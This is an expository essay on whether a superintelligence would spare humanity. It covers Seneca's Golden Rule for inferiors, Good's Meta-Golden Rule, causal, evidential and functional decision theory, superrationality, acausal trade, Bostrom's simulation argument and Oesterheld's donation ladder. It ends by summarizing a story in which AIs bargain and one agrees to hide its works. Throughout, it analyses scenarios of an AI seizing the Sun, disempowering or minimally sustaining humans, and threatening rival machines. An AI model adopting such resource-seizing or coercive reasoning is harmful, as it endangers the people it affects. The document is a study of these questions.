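# Would a superintelligence treat humans as humans treat weaker beings? Arguments from acausal cooperation, simulation and precedent

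## The rule about inferiors and superiors, and the concepts needed to test it

The rule that people should treat their inferiors as they would want their superiors to treat them is a version of the Golden Rule for parties of unequal power. Moralists have applied it to slaves and animals. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have applied it to superintelligence, a hypothetical machine intelligence far beyond human ability in nearly every field. Humans would be to such a machine roughly what animals are to humans now, and several writers have looked for a reason for it to spare humans even if it felt nothing for them. Here, to spare a weaker party means to leave it alive and free at some sacrifice to oneself, without necessarily helping it.

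The Roman philosopher Seneca gave the rule its classic form in the forty-seventh of his letters to Lucilius, titled *On Master and Slave* in English: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your betters." He was writing to slave owners. He argues that owner and slave come from the same stock and breathe and die alike. He also argues that luck can change, so an owner who despises a slave despises a condition he may fall into himself. In the massacres of Marius's day, men of high birth lost everything, and one ended up as a shepherd and another as caretaker of a country cottage. In a 2023 translation, *Live kindly with your servants*, Seneca tells the owner to remember, whenever he considers how much he can get away with, that his own master can do as much to him. When an imagined owner protests that he has no master, Seneca answers that he may have one yet, as Hecuba and Croesus did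 late in life.

The rule is flawed as advice about self-interest. Imagining himself enslaved can soften an owner's feelings toward his slaves, but being kind to them does not lead whoever enslaves him later to be kind to him. That person will probably never hear of his kindness and owes him nothing for it.

J. Howard Moore, who taught zoology at a Chicago high school, extended the rule to all creatures in *The Universal Kinship* (1906): "Do to beings below you as you would be done by beings above you." He had in mind animals such as the horse, squirrel, tortoise and katydid. People who mistreat an animal don't risk changing places with it, so Moore appealed to pity instead.

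### Good's Meta-Golden Rule

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author, brought the rule into writing on AI. His essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era soon afterwards. While considering how bad that might be, Vinge told readers to think of how humans relate to animals. He then mentioned, in a parenthesis, what he called I. J. Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Good was a British statistician who in 1965 described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine cleverer than any human designs still cleverer ones.

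Vinge thought the idea wonderful and paradoxical. He reported that most of his friends did not believe it, "since the game-theoretic payoff is so hard to articulate". He hinted that it might matter anyway, because if humans managed to follow the rule, that would be some evidence of how plausible such kindness is in this universe.

It is unclear where Good stated the rule. Vinge clearly remembered hearing it in the 1960s but could not find it in print, and he used his list of references to ask for help finding it. A shorter version of the essay, Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), contains neither the rule nor the request. The closest thing in Good's writings is an article on extraterrestrial life that *The Listener* printed in 1965 and Good revised twice, the last time as *The Chief Entities* (1980). In it he supposed that ancient civilizations, or their machines, settled the galaxy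 long ago and now watch the Earth as part of a "galactic zoo". He expected them to show themselves soon after humans build an ultraintelligent machine.

That picture includes beings above humans and machines or lesser creatures below them, which is everything the rule needs, but the 1980 text does not state the rule. Good also takes a bleak view of motives in it. He wrote that if people found robots on the back of the moon and judged them a danger to colonization, they would be tempted to destroy most of them and keep a few in captivity for research. He expected "fear of retaliation" to govern galactic politics more than ethics would, at least until humans reached "cosmic maturity". Good published other pieces on the same theme in the 1960s, and he may have stated the rule in one of those, or he may have said it in a conversation. The wording in circulation is Vinge's paraphrase.

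Vinge's correspondents did find "metalaw", invented by a Washington lawyer, Andrew Haley. *Time* magazine reported Haley's talk to the International Astronautical Congress in Rome, which *Xenology*, a treatise on extraterrestrial life, dates to 1956. Haley thought the ordinary Golden Rule might fail with beings of a different kind, who may not want what humans want, so he proposed treating them as they want to be treated. His rule addresses a difference in nature, whereas Good's concerns a difference in power. A powerful being would lose nothing by ignoring Haley's rule either.

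### Why ordinary reciprocity gives the strong no reason

Vinge's complaint about the payoff belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its standard model of cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose whether to cooperate or defect, at the same time and without communicating. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

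| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row gets more by defecting, whatever Column does. If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 instead of 3, and if Column defects, Row gets 1 instead of 0. The same holds for Column. If both players reason this way, each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

Repeating the game can give self-interested players a reason to cooperate. Suppose that after every round there is a chance d of another, and that each player will cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. A player who always cooperates can expect 3/(1 − d) in total. A player who defects at once gets 5 and then 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperation is at least as good whenever d is one half or more. Most accounts of how self-interested creatures come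 to treat each other decently are more elaborate versions of this calculation.

The sum works only because the injured player can hold the defector down to 1 in every later round. A party that can seize what it wants and destroy the previous owner keeps its first-round gain and faces no later rounds. David Hume wrote in 1751 that if rational creatures lived among us but were too weak ever to make us feel their resentment, the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us. Animals are worse placed than Hume's creatures, since they cannot make an offer, understand a threat or keep a promise. People do keep cows and dogs alive for what they provide, but a superintelligence that could do every human job better and more cheaply would lack even that motive. *Ethics for Extraterrestrials*, an essay on how humans might treat aliens, asks of human conquerors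 of some future planet, "Absent cause to be nice, why would we be nice?" It argues that people have mostly granted moral standing to others when it served their own interests.

If the weak party cannot pay, someone else must. Let c be what it costs the strong party to spare the weak one, and b the value of some payment from elsewhere. For an agent that cares only about its own goals, sparing is worthwhile when

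b × [P(payment if it spares) − P(payment if it does not)] > c

The bracket has to be greater than zero. This dependence condition means that what the stronger party receives must depend on whether it spares the weaker one. A benefit worth a thousand times the cost gives no reason to spare if it would arrive either way, but it gives a sufficient reason if sparing raises its probability by a fifth of a percentage point, since the expected gain is then twice the cost. Arguments for mercy often emphasize the size of b, which is easy to make enormous, but much of the difficulty is in justifying a value for the bracket.

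The word "if" can mean two things. An act can make a payment more likely by causing it, or it can merely be a sign that the payment is coming. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should care about acts that are only signs.

### Newcomb's problem and three rules of choice

The test case for this disagreement is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds a thousand dollars, and an opaque box holds either a million dollars or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast your choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast that you would take just that box.

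An agent that follows causal decision theory judges each act by its effects. The money is already in the box or it is not, and the agent's choice cannot change that. Taking both boxes yields a thousand dollars more in either case, so the agent takes both.

Evidential decision theory tells an agent to weigh what each act indicates about the outcome. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, those who take only the opaque box can expect 990,000 dollars, and those who take both can expect 11,000. The evidential agent therefore takes only the opaque box, and with these sums it would do so for any accuracy above 50.05 percent.

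Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out under that name in 2017, starts from the idea that to forecast the agent's choice, the predictor must have worked through something like the agent's own decision procedure. The prediction and the choice can therefore match without either affecting the other, just as two calculators adding the same numbers show the same total. An agent following the theory asks what would happen if its procedure gave a particular output wherever anyone runs or models it, and concludes that it should take one box.

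Evidential and functional agents choose differently when an act is a symptom of something and no one has modelled the agent. In the usual example, a gene causes both a liking for cigarettes and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. On the simplest reading, an evidential agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the gene. Defenders of evidential decision theory reply that an agent who has already noticed its own craving learns nothing more from the act.

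| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | Opaque box only | Opaque box only |
| Prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Harmless smoking, shared gene | Smoke | Abstain, on the simplest reading | Smoke |

Philosophers are divided, with 39 percent favouring taking both boxes and 31 percent favouring taking one in the 2020 PhilPapers survey. Nobody knows which of these rules a superintelligence would follow, or whether it would follow a different one, and several of the arguments for mercy depend on the answer.

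The forum post *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* applies two of the decision theories to the Golden Rule. For a causal decision theorist, following the rule may be irrational when it does not cause the best outcome. An evidential decision theorist might follow it after noticing that people who treat others well tend to do well themselves. The post acknowledges that this correlation need not be causal. It would also give a superintelligence little reason to follow the rule, since statistics about human lives are weak evidence about a different kind of mind. The link between agents that reason alike is much stronger.

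### Superrationality and acausal trade

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, made that link the basis of a theory of cooperation in his *Scientific American* column of June 1983. Suppose that all the players in a prisoner's dilemma are rational, and that each knows the others are. If reason determines the choice, it determines the same choice for everyone. The only possible outcomes are then 3 each if both players cooperate and 1 each if both defect, so a player who understands this cooperates. Hofstadter called this superrationality, the principle that agents who reason alike should choose as if choosing for all of them.

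Hofstadter tried it on twenty friends. Each chose once, without consulting the others, whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied against all nineteen other players, with the payoffs in the table above paid in dollars. Everyone would have received 57 dollars if all had cooperated and 19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector received 43 dollars and each cooperator 15. In a second trial, Hofstadter offered readers a lottery with a prize of a million dollars divided by the total number of entries. Readers could claim as many entries as they liked by writing a number on a postcard, and some wrote numbers so large that the prize shrank to almost nothing.

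Superrationality applies only to players who reason alike, and the twenty friends evidently did not, so these results don't refute it. They do show that players can end up worse off by wrongly assuming that others reason as they do. Each of the six cooperators would have done better if everyone had defected.

Suppose the other player's choice matches yours with probability q. Under the payoffs above, an evidential agent values cooperating at 3q and defecting at 5 − 4q, so it cooperates when q exceeds 5/7, or about 71 percent. A causal agent defects at any q, even against a copy of itself.

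Acausal trade extends the idea from Hofstadter's players, who were equals in identical positions, to parties who differ. It is an exchange between agents who cannot communicate or affect each other, in which each acts on its prediction of the other's policy. For example, two civilizations might be too far apart for any signal to pass between them. One values sculptures and the other values forests, wherever they are. Each has a hundred units of matter. In the sculpture-lovers' region a unit makes one sculpture or three forests, and in the forest-lovers' region it makes one forest or three sculptures. Each civilization gets a hundred of what it values if both produce for themselves, and three hundred if both produce for each other.

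Each civilization is tempted to cheat, because it would have four hundred if it kept its own matter while the other worked for it. No court or messenger can stop that, but cheating can be prevented if each predicts well enough to know what the other will do, and works for the other only if it expects the other to work for it on the same condition. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, except that cooperation now depends on prediction instead of repetition. It also requires good grounds for believing that the distant partner exists, and for knowing what it wants.

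Humans make poor partners in such a trade with a superintelligence because they predict it badly and own little that it could not take. An incentive large enough to matter would have to come from a powerful third party that cares, for whatever reason, how the weak fare. Bostrom's later paper *AI creation and the cosmic host* suggests some candidates. It uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever entities have preferences that prevail at the largest scale, which might include galactic civilizations, other superintelligences, divine beings, or simulators.

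### The simulation argument

In this report, a simulator is whoever runs a simulated world and can reward, punish or end what is in it. The reason to take simulators seriously is an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* He assumed that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced the workings of a human brain in enough detail. He estimated that simulating the entire mental history of humankind, which he called an ancestor-simulation, would take roughly 10^33 to 10^36 operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 operations a second, so it could complete a whole history in one second with a millionth of its capacity. An advanced civilization that wanted such simulations could therefore run huge numbers of them.

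How many minds like ours would then be inside one? Bostrom's formula for the fraction is

f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1)

f_P is the fraction of human-level civilizations that survive to a "posthuman" stage, where they have most of the technology that physics permits. f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilizations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and N_I is the average number that interested civilizations run. The 1 in the denominator stands for the unsimulated history. Population size cancels out because the formula uses the same population for simulated and real histories.

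Suppose that one civilization in a hundred reaches the posthuman stage, that one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations, and that each interested one runs a million. The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100, so f_sim is 100/101, or about 99 percent. But if only one posthuman civilization in a million is interested, the product falls to 0.01 and f_sim to about 1 percent.

Since N_I could be immense, f_sim will be close to 1 unless f_P or f_I is close to zero. Bostrom therefore concluded that at least one of three propositions is true: almost no civilizations reach the posthuman stage, almost no posthuman civilizations want to run ancestor-simulations, or almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations. He did not say which, and thought it sensible to divide one's confidence roughly evenly among them.

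A further principle connects this fraction to what you should believe about yourself. If x percent of observers with human-type experiences live in simulations, and nothing in your own experience is evidence about whether you are one of them, you should be x percent confident that you are in a simulation. Bostrom compared this to a harmless DNA sequence that x percent of people carry without any outward sign. Someone who has never been tested should put their chance of carrying it at x percent.

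People inside a simulation may build computers and run simulations of their own, so a simulator may also live in someone else's simulation. Base reality is the physical world that is not running on anyone's computer. No one, however powerful, can easily prove that they are in base reality, so even the strongest mind on Earth may have a superior.

The formula, though, counts histories of people like us. A superintelligence deciding what to do with humanity would instead need to know what fraction of the minds facing that decision are in simulations. That depends on whether simulators run histories up to such a point, and Bostrom noted that they might not. A simulated civilization that becomes posthuman may need too much computing power to keep running, in which case its simulators would probably switch it off just beforehand. The argument also doesn't establish what simulators want. A mind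 persuaded that it lives in a simulation still has no reason to be merciful unless it also has grounds for thinking that its simulators care at all, and that they favour mercy over cruelty or efficiency.

### Four proposed payments

Some of the proposals place a superintelligence in a hierarchy of minds, an ordering of agents by power in which each could destroy those below it and has reason to fear those above. Writers have suggested four ways in which sparing humans might pay such a machine:

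- Superrational cooperation: agents throughout the hierarchy reason alike, so one that spares those below it can expect those above to spare it.
- Precedent: a machine that spares humans helps to establish a practice that later and stronger minds will apply to the machine in its turn.
- Judgement by simulators: the world may be a test, and its makers may reward or punish its inhabitants for how they treat the weak, a possibility that Bostrom raised in his 2003 paper.
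- Promised simulations: humans commit themselves to building, if they survive, rewarding simulations, whose makers give an AI resources outside the simulation if it spares the humans inside.

Three questions apply to each argument. Who rewards the stronger party for sparing the weaker? Does the reward depend on the sparing? Does it matter how humans treat animals, given that humans are the stronger party in that relationship?

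## The superrational argument for sparing the weak, premise by premise

Hofstadter's twenty friends were equals, and any of them could help any other. Between a superintelligence and humans, the help would run only one way. The superrational argument for mercy gets around this by supposing that the superintelligence may have a superior of its own. It goes as follows:

1. Almost any agent, however strong, may face a stronger one that could destroy it.
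2. Agents at every level of the hierarchy face the same kind of choice about those below them: spare the weaker party at some cost, or take what it has.
3. Agents that reason alike tend to make this choice alike.
4. An agent that spares those below it therefore has better grounds for expecting those above to spare it.
5. This improvement in its prospects is worth more than the sparing costs.

Step 4 fails for a causal decision theorist, because a machine's treatment of humans will not affect a superior that has never heard of them. An evidential agent takes its own mercy as evidence that a superior will be merciful too, and a functional agent sees its own choice and the superior's as outputs of the same decision procedure.

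### Helping one party and receiving help from another

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the player you help is also the one who can help you. In the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Gary Drescher (2009) argued that superrationality does not require this. Your decision whether to help one person may mirror a second person's decision whether to help you. The reasoning still holds even though you have no influence over the second person, who may never learn what you did. Drescher thinks it holds even when you already know that the second person has helped you.

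Drescher supports that last claim with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts a million dollars in the large box only if it predicts that you would take that box alone after seeing the money. Drescher argues that even when you can see the million, you should leave the thousand dollars in the other box, because anyone disposed to take both would have found the large one empty. He concedes that this is shockingly counterintuitive. If he is right, a machine that a stronger one has already spared would still have a reason to spare humans.

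Drescher had earlier set out the idea in *Good and Real* (2006), calling it "subjunctive reciprocity". The idea supports step 4 well for agents that are perfectly rational and know each other to be so. In 2009 he said it was an open question whether enough of the link remains among less ideal reasoners.

Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) introduces differences of power. The paper is mostly about agents in parts of the universe too far apart ever to interact, who could still further each other's goals if they reason alike. One part deals with agents who can help others but can never receive help from those same agents. The basic case is the donation ladder, a game in which many people are placed in a list and each either gives the next person 5 dollars or keeps 2. Nobody knows their own place in the list, and all use similar decision procedures.

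A purely causal agent keeps the 2 dollars, and repeating the game would not change that, because players further down cannot reward or punish those further up. But if all n players choose alike, they average 5(n − 1)/n dollars by cooperating and 2 dollars by defecting. Cooperation is better even on a list of two, where it averages 2.50 dollars.

Oesterheld then applies the ladder to power, using a thought experiment in which you lead a civilization that comes across a much more primitive one. Your advisers say it can barely defend itself and recommend destroying it and using its resources. Most civilizations hide, so none knows which is the strongest. Oesterheld thinks you have good reason to ignore the advisers if you believe your choice correlates strongly enough with those of other civilizations.

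This comes closer to the full argument than anything in Drescher, whose account, as Oesterheld notes, concerns agents on Earth. But the ladder still depends on the assumptions that the players think alike, that they don't know their rank, and that a gift is worth more to the receiver than to the giver. Oesterheld thinks the conditions for superrationality usually fail among people on Earth, which is why he turned to the wider universe.

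Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, have since turned the argument into a rule that agents at every level of power should treat the weak well, because each is weak in relation to someone. They focus mostly on step 1. They argue that because the universe is 13.8 billion years old, an AI built on Earth that took whatever it liked would risk being found by something older and stronger. This is a fair reason for thinking that p, the chance of a superior, is above zero. They also describe an alliance of cooperators that would look into a newcomer's past and protect only those who had behaved well. This is ordinary reciprocity enforced by the alliance, so it requires that the alliance exists and can find out what happened on Earth. The superrational argument requires only that the superior reasons in the same way.

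### How strong the correlation has to be

With c still the cost of sparing, let b be the value of being spared, p the probability that a stronger agent exists and will decide one's fate, and r the amount by which one's own sparing raises the chance that this agent spares. For an agent that takes such correlations into account, sparing pays when

p × r × b > c

The product p × r corresponds to the bracketed term in the dependence condition. In a long donation ladder, p is close to 1, b is 5 and c is 2, so r has to exceed 0.4. Oesterheld reaches the same threshold for two players who are certain of each other's existence. What each can give the other must be worth more than the giver's sacrifice divided by r. If each player is 80 percent likely to match the other's choice, then r is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the gift must be worth more than five-thirds of the sacrifice.

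A value of c for humanity comes from a writer who rejects the conclusion. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, imagines an AI that encloses the Sun in solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson sphere. To keep the Earth lit, it would have to leave a gap. The gap would cost it the share of sunlight that the Earth intercepts, which is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as its orbit:

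πR² / 4πD² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Suppose that being spared by a superior would be worth the Sun's whole output to the AI (b = 1), and that the chance of there being a superior is one in a hundred (p = 0.01). Then r must exceed 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ / 0.01, or 4.5 × 10⁻⁸. Sparing humans is therefore worthwhile for the AI if it raises the AI's chance of being spared by more than about one in 22 million.

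This threshold is very low. In discussing how much correlation his own scheme needs, Oesterheld supposes that 99.99 percent of agents do not correlate with us at all, and that our cooperation makes each of the remaining 0.01 percent 1 percent more likely to cooperate. If the superior is a random draw from such a population, r is 0.0001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶, which is 22 times the threshold. These numbers are illustrative and unmeasured, but they show how little correlation would be needed if sunlight were all the superior gave up by sparing the weak.

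Yudkowsky concludes that superintelligences with no concern for humans will not give up even this much sunlight. He compares the request to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault will refuse even such a tiny share of his wealth unless he wants what the money would buy. Yudkowsky also doesn't expect humans to earn the sunlight by trade, because people stopped paying for many horses' hay once they had cars, even though the horses could still work.

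Yudkowsky was answering people who think that an AI will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large, and his essay does not work through superrationality. The inequality still supports him on one point, because if r is zero, it fails however little the AI would give up by sparing humans. Yudkowsky is a founder of functional decision theory, so he has no general objection to acausal reasoning. His co-author Soares also denies that such reasoning would lead an AI to treat humans well.

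Relying on a very small r raises another difficulty. Yudkowsky observes that someone who handed out 77 dollars at random would run out of money before funding three billion things, and there are many more possible things than that. A machine willing to act on a chance of one in 22 million could think of many other uses for the same sunlight that might improve its prospects with an unknown superior, including defences against it. The value of r must also be a net figure, after subtracting any superiors whose choices run opposite to the machine's own.

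Oesterheld argues that correlations of this opposite kind are rare. If you learned that one randomly chosen agent had cooperated, you would raise your estimate of how many others do. Negative correlation is also mathematically limited. If we score cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, the average covariance between two agents' choices in a group of n can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(n − 1)), which approaches zero as n grows. This makes a positive r more plausible than a negative one, but it does not establish how large r is.

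The sunlight figure is also a minimum. Spared humans would be free and might build a competing superintelligence. They would also still occupy a planet that the AI could mine. The table gives the r that an AI would need at two costs, with b still equal to 1.

| Chance of a stronger agent (p) | r needed if sparing costs 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | r needed if sparing costs one thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.002 |
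| 0.01 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00045 | No r is enough |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | No r is enough | No r is enough |

If leaving humans free lost the machine one thousandth of what it could otherwise gain, and p were 0.01, the machine would need a correlation about as strong as we might hope to find between two people who had read the same book on decision theory. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much the machine would actually give up, which we can't work out from the geometry of a Dyson sphere.

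### An agent that knows it is at the top

An agent with nobody above it has a p of zero, so the inequality fails. Oesterheld uses a ladder on which everyone knows their position to show how this failure spreads to the agents below. The first player has no one to receive from and keeps the 2 dollars. The second player can work this out, expects nothing from the first whatever it does, and so also defects. The third can work out the second's reasoning, and so on down the ladder, until player 42 defects because it can predict the reasoning of the previous 41. Cooperation unravels in the same way in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when both players know which round is the last.

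Oesterheld suggests that people some way down the list might cooperate anyway, if they assume that the person before them will choose as they do and don't think about the start of the chain. That may be true of people, but it would be strange to hope for it from a superintelligence, which would presumably notice the chain immediately.

The unravelling would not occur if agents did not know their rank, and a superintelligence may well be unable to establish that it is the strongest. Updatelessness, a feature of some decision theories, is a second way to prevent it. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have committed to before receiving its information. In the standard example, a perfect predictor asks you for 100 dollars if a coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, the predictor gives you 10,000 dollars, but only if you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, the expected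 value of being someone who pays is 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars. An updateless agent therefore pays even after seeing the coin land tails, whereas an ordinary agent keeps its money.

In the same way, an updateless agent at the top would spare those below it, because before it knew its rank it would have wanted everyone to do so. But while the agent in the coin toss was once uncertain of the result, a superintelligence may never have been uncertain which agent in the hierarchy it would turn out to be, and it would need a reason to act as if it had been. Oesterheld notes that causal agents would sometimes make themselves updateless in advance, but only about predictors or copies modelled on them after the change. That does not cover a superior that already exists.

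A machine that is the strongest in its region may also have a reason to spare the weak if its goals extend far enough. Suppose it wants there to be paperclips anywhere in the universe, including regions it can never visit. Machines that share its goal may be weak in other regions. If it spares the weak in its own region, that is evidence that strong agents elsewhere are sparing those weaker paperclip makers. Oesterheld gives a similar example, in which a man called Luca can easily further the goals of beings in other universes who can do nothing for him. He has reason to do so because, if he does, agents he cannot help are more likely to further his goals.

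A machine that cares about the whole universe can also add up weak correlations, whereas one that depends on a single superior has only that superior's r to rely on. If the first machine's cooperation makes each of a billion agents 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, it can expect ten million more to do so. But Oesterheld makes concern for distant places a condition of taking part, and a machine that wants paperclips only on Earth, or wants only its own survival, does not meet that condition.

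### Agents too unlike to be correlated

Step 3 depends on a correlation between the superintelligence's choice and that of whatever is above it. Those two might have a good deal in common, so large differences between human and machine minds need not break the argument here. The difficulty is deciding what the superior's choice correlates with.

Oesterheld's rule of thumb is that if you do something only because of some reason X, you learn nothing about agents who don't know or care about X. A machine that spares humans on superrational grounds therefore gets evidence only about superiors that also accept superrationality. A ruthless superior that has considered the idea and dismissed it will act the same whether or not the machine spares humans. In the model, this means multiplying r by the share of possible superiors that accept superrationality, which nobody knows.

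He thinks the remaining correlations may still extend to very different minds, since evidential decision theory, for instance, is compatible with almost any set of goals. But he says there is no agreed account of how choices made in different situations correlate, and there still isn't one. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published his paper, lists later work in its *Overview* of the field, including *Asymmetric ECL* and *Are our choices analogous to AIs' choices?* (ECL stands for evidential cooperation in large worlds, the newer name for his idea.) The center does not currently count the subject among its research priorities.

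A clever machine might spare only agents at its own level or higher and still hope that stronger agents will spare it. Oesterheld gives an example that answers this well. A player called Dennis proposes that everyone should cooperate except people called Dennis. The other players have no reason to adopt his rule, and one called Dana, reasoning the same way, would make the exception for herself. Similarly, a machine that spares only its equals and superiors should expect its own superior to do the same, and therefore not to spare it.

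Superior intelligence is a bigger problem for step 3 than selfish rules are. In another of Oesterheld's stories, a player is about to post a card that says "cooperate" when a postal worker, whose forecasts are nearly always right, tells him that 18 of the 19 other players will defect. The player's own choice is now almost worthless as evidence of what the others will do, because the forecast is much better evidence. A superintelligence could be in this position much of the time. It could model how strong civilizations develop, or search the sky for the remains of their victims. The more it learned this way about how the strong treat the weak, the less it would learn from its own choices, and the lower its r would be.

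### Linear goals

The paperclip maker also has linear goals, since it values each further unit of resources as much as the last. This is a problem for step 5. Imagine three such machines that want different things and hold 1, 100 and 10,000 units of matter. The two stronger machines could each seize the holdings of the next one down. If both refrain, the weakest keeps 1 unit that it would have lost. The middle one gives up the 1 unit it could have seized but keeps its own 100, a gain of 99. The strongest gives up 100 and gets nothing in return. These changes add up to zero, so a machine that had no idea which of the three it was would gain nothing on average from a rule that all machines spare the weak.

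The donation ladder avoids this problem by assuming that 2 dollars given up become 5 dollars received. But when the strong can use matter as efficiently as the weak, leaving it with the weak gives them no more than the strong give up. Oesterheld describes a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples, each with a hundred tons of steel. They reason identically, but neither can help the other without an equal loss, so no bargain would benefit both. He expects such pure cases to be rare, because most resources suit some goals better than others.

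A superintelligence that has taken the Sun, but doesn't know whether anything stronger exists, resembles the middle machine, which gains a lot from mercy. That gain comes from what the strongest machine gives up, so the strongest has the most to gain from finding an exception.

The assumption that b = 1 is also questionable, because it means that a merciful superior would let the machine keep the whole Sun. The machine intends to leave humans only the light that falls on the Earth. If its superior took the same share and left the machine 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, b would equal c, and p × r would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible. One could reply that humans would keep nearly all the sunlight they use now, so the equivalent treatment would let the machine keep everything it uses. The argument doesn't establish which of these two policies the superior's choice would match.

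The machine could also keep humans alive on very little energy. Yudkowsky estimates that running every living human body takes about 800 gigawatts, roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. People kept this way would be alive but hardly free, and a machine that treated them so could expect, at best, to be kept the same way by its own superior.

The argument for sparing the weak is much easier to make if agents' goals have diminishing returns. An agent with such goals gets most of what it wants from the first small portion of its resources, so the strong give up units they hardly value and the weak keep the ones they value most. Sparing the weak then creates a surplus to share, and even a tiny reserve left by a stronger agent would be worth a lot to a weaker one.

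### Beings that make no choice of their own

The argument does not require the weak to give anything back, but it might require them to be capable of taking part. Oesterheld holds that superrational cooperators lose nothing by excluding every agent that does not cooperate superrationally. Each cooperator knows that this rule will never be used against it, so the rule avoids Dennis's mistake. Any stricter rule would be risky, because it would give the cooperator reason to fear being excluded itself.

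Animals fall outside that line. A hen has no policy toward the weak that depends on what she expects from the strong. Humans can follow the reasoning, but most of Hofstadter's friends defected anyway, so a machine could reasonably classify humans as non-cooperators. Oesterheld adds that correlation is a matter of degree, so the line isn't sharp, and that helping an agent is worth more the more closely its choices correlate with one's own. By that measure, humans would rank far below another superintelligence. But the machine has a reason to be cautious, because a far more capable being may consider its deliberations as negligible as a hen's and could then apply the same rule to it.

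In formal models of this kind of cooperation, the strong can still have reason to exclude the weak. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats the cooperation as a bargaining problem among agents who are uncertain of each other's values and circumstances. A natural agreement for them is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what each would have had without a deal. Treutlein finds that this agreement is sometimes unstable, because some of the cooperators can do better by leaving and dealing only with each other. In a hierarchy of minds, the strong would be the most likely to leave. Treutlein also leaves open how to model what agents would do without cooperation. That gap is serious for the weak, who would have very little bargaining power if the model assumed that the strong take everything when there is no deal.

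Beings who take no part in the cooperation could still benefit if the participants care about them. Oesterheld recommends that every cooperator pursue a weighted sum of all the cooperators' goals, and he notes that most people care at least a little about animals. If many distant agents want creatures like hens or humans left in peace, a superintelligence that joined the scheme would have a reason to leave them in peace, whether or not the creatures understood why. It would be acting for those agents, and the strength of its reason would depend on how many of them there are and what else they want from it.

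## Superintelligences that do not know whether they are the strongest

The superrational argument leaves open who the stronger agent is and why it might think like a new superintelligence. The essayist Scott Alexander offered an answer in his short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, where the stronger agent is a superintelligence that another species built earlier. It too began without knowing what else already existed.

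### A bargain with an older rival

The story opens about 2.3 billion years ago near the centre of the galaxy, where a species on a dying planet switches on a machine named 9-tsiak. The machine's only goal is to maximize a quantity it knows as A. Within milliseconds it reasons as follows:

1. The universe is billions of years old, so other superintelligences almost certainly came first.
2. A head start of even a few days would make a rival unbeatable, and the rival would have no use for A.
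3. Given thousands of years, 9-tsiak could build weapons that ruin whole regions of space, and could use them to extract a small concession when the rival arrives.
4. If it can predict how that negotiation would end, it need not wait for it.

It therefore builds a model of the rival it most fears, which addresses it as Younger Brother, and bargains with the model.

Older Brother is frightened as well. It may be the oldest, but it could not have known that when it woke, since only one superintelligence in the universe can be first. It asks 9-tsiak to imagine two inhabited star systems a thousand light years apart. A machine that wakes in one can't tell whether a machine from the other is already on its way, and each has an even chance of annihilation. Older Brother argues that both do better if whichever proves stronger protects the other's values, so far as it conveniently can, and 9-tsiak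 agrees. The two machines could merge their goals, which Alexander calls a values handshake, or the stronger could leave the weaker its own star system.

So far the bargain covers only superintelligences. Older Brother points out that it can't promote its values if nobody ever builds it, and asks 9-tsiak to spare the species that might. 9-tsiak refuses, arguing that beings who don't exist have no leverage. Older Brother then threatens that if it is built, it will destroy any superintelligence that would have wiped out its makers. 9-tsiak objects that Older Brother would already exist by then and would gain nothing by carrying out the threat.

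Older Brother answers with Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver who reads people perfectly finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to town only if the man will pay on arrival. Once in town, the man gains nothing by paying, but the driver would have left behind anyone who reasons that way. Older Brother intends to be an agent that keeps its word in such cases. 9-tsiak gives in and promises to stay away from every star system that has or might produce an intelligent species. It also promises to hide its engineering works, because even a vanished star could change the values that a species gives its machine.

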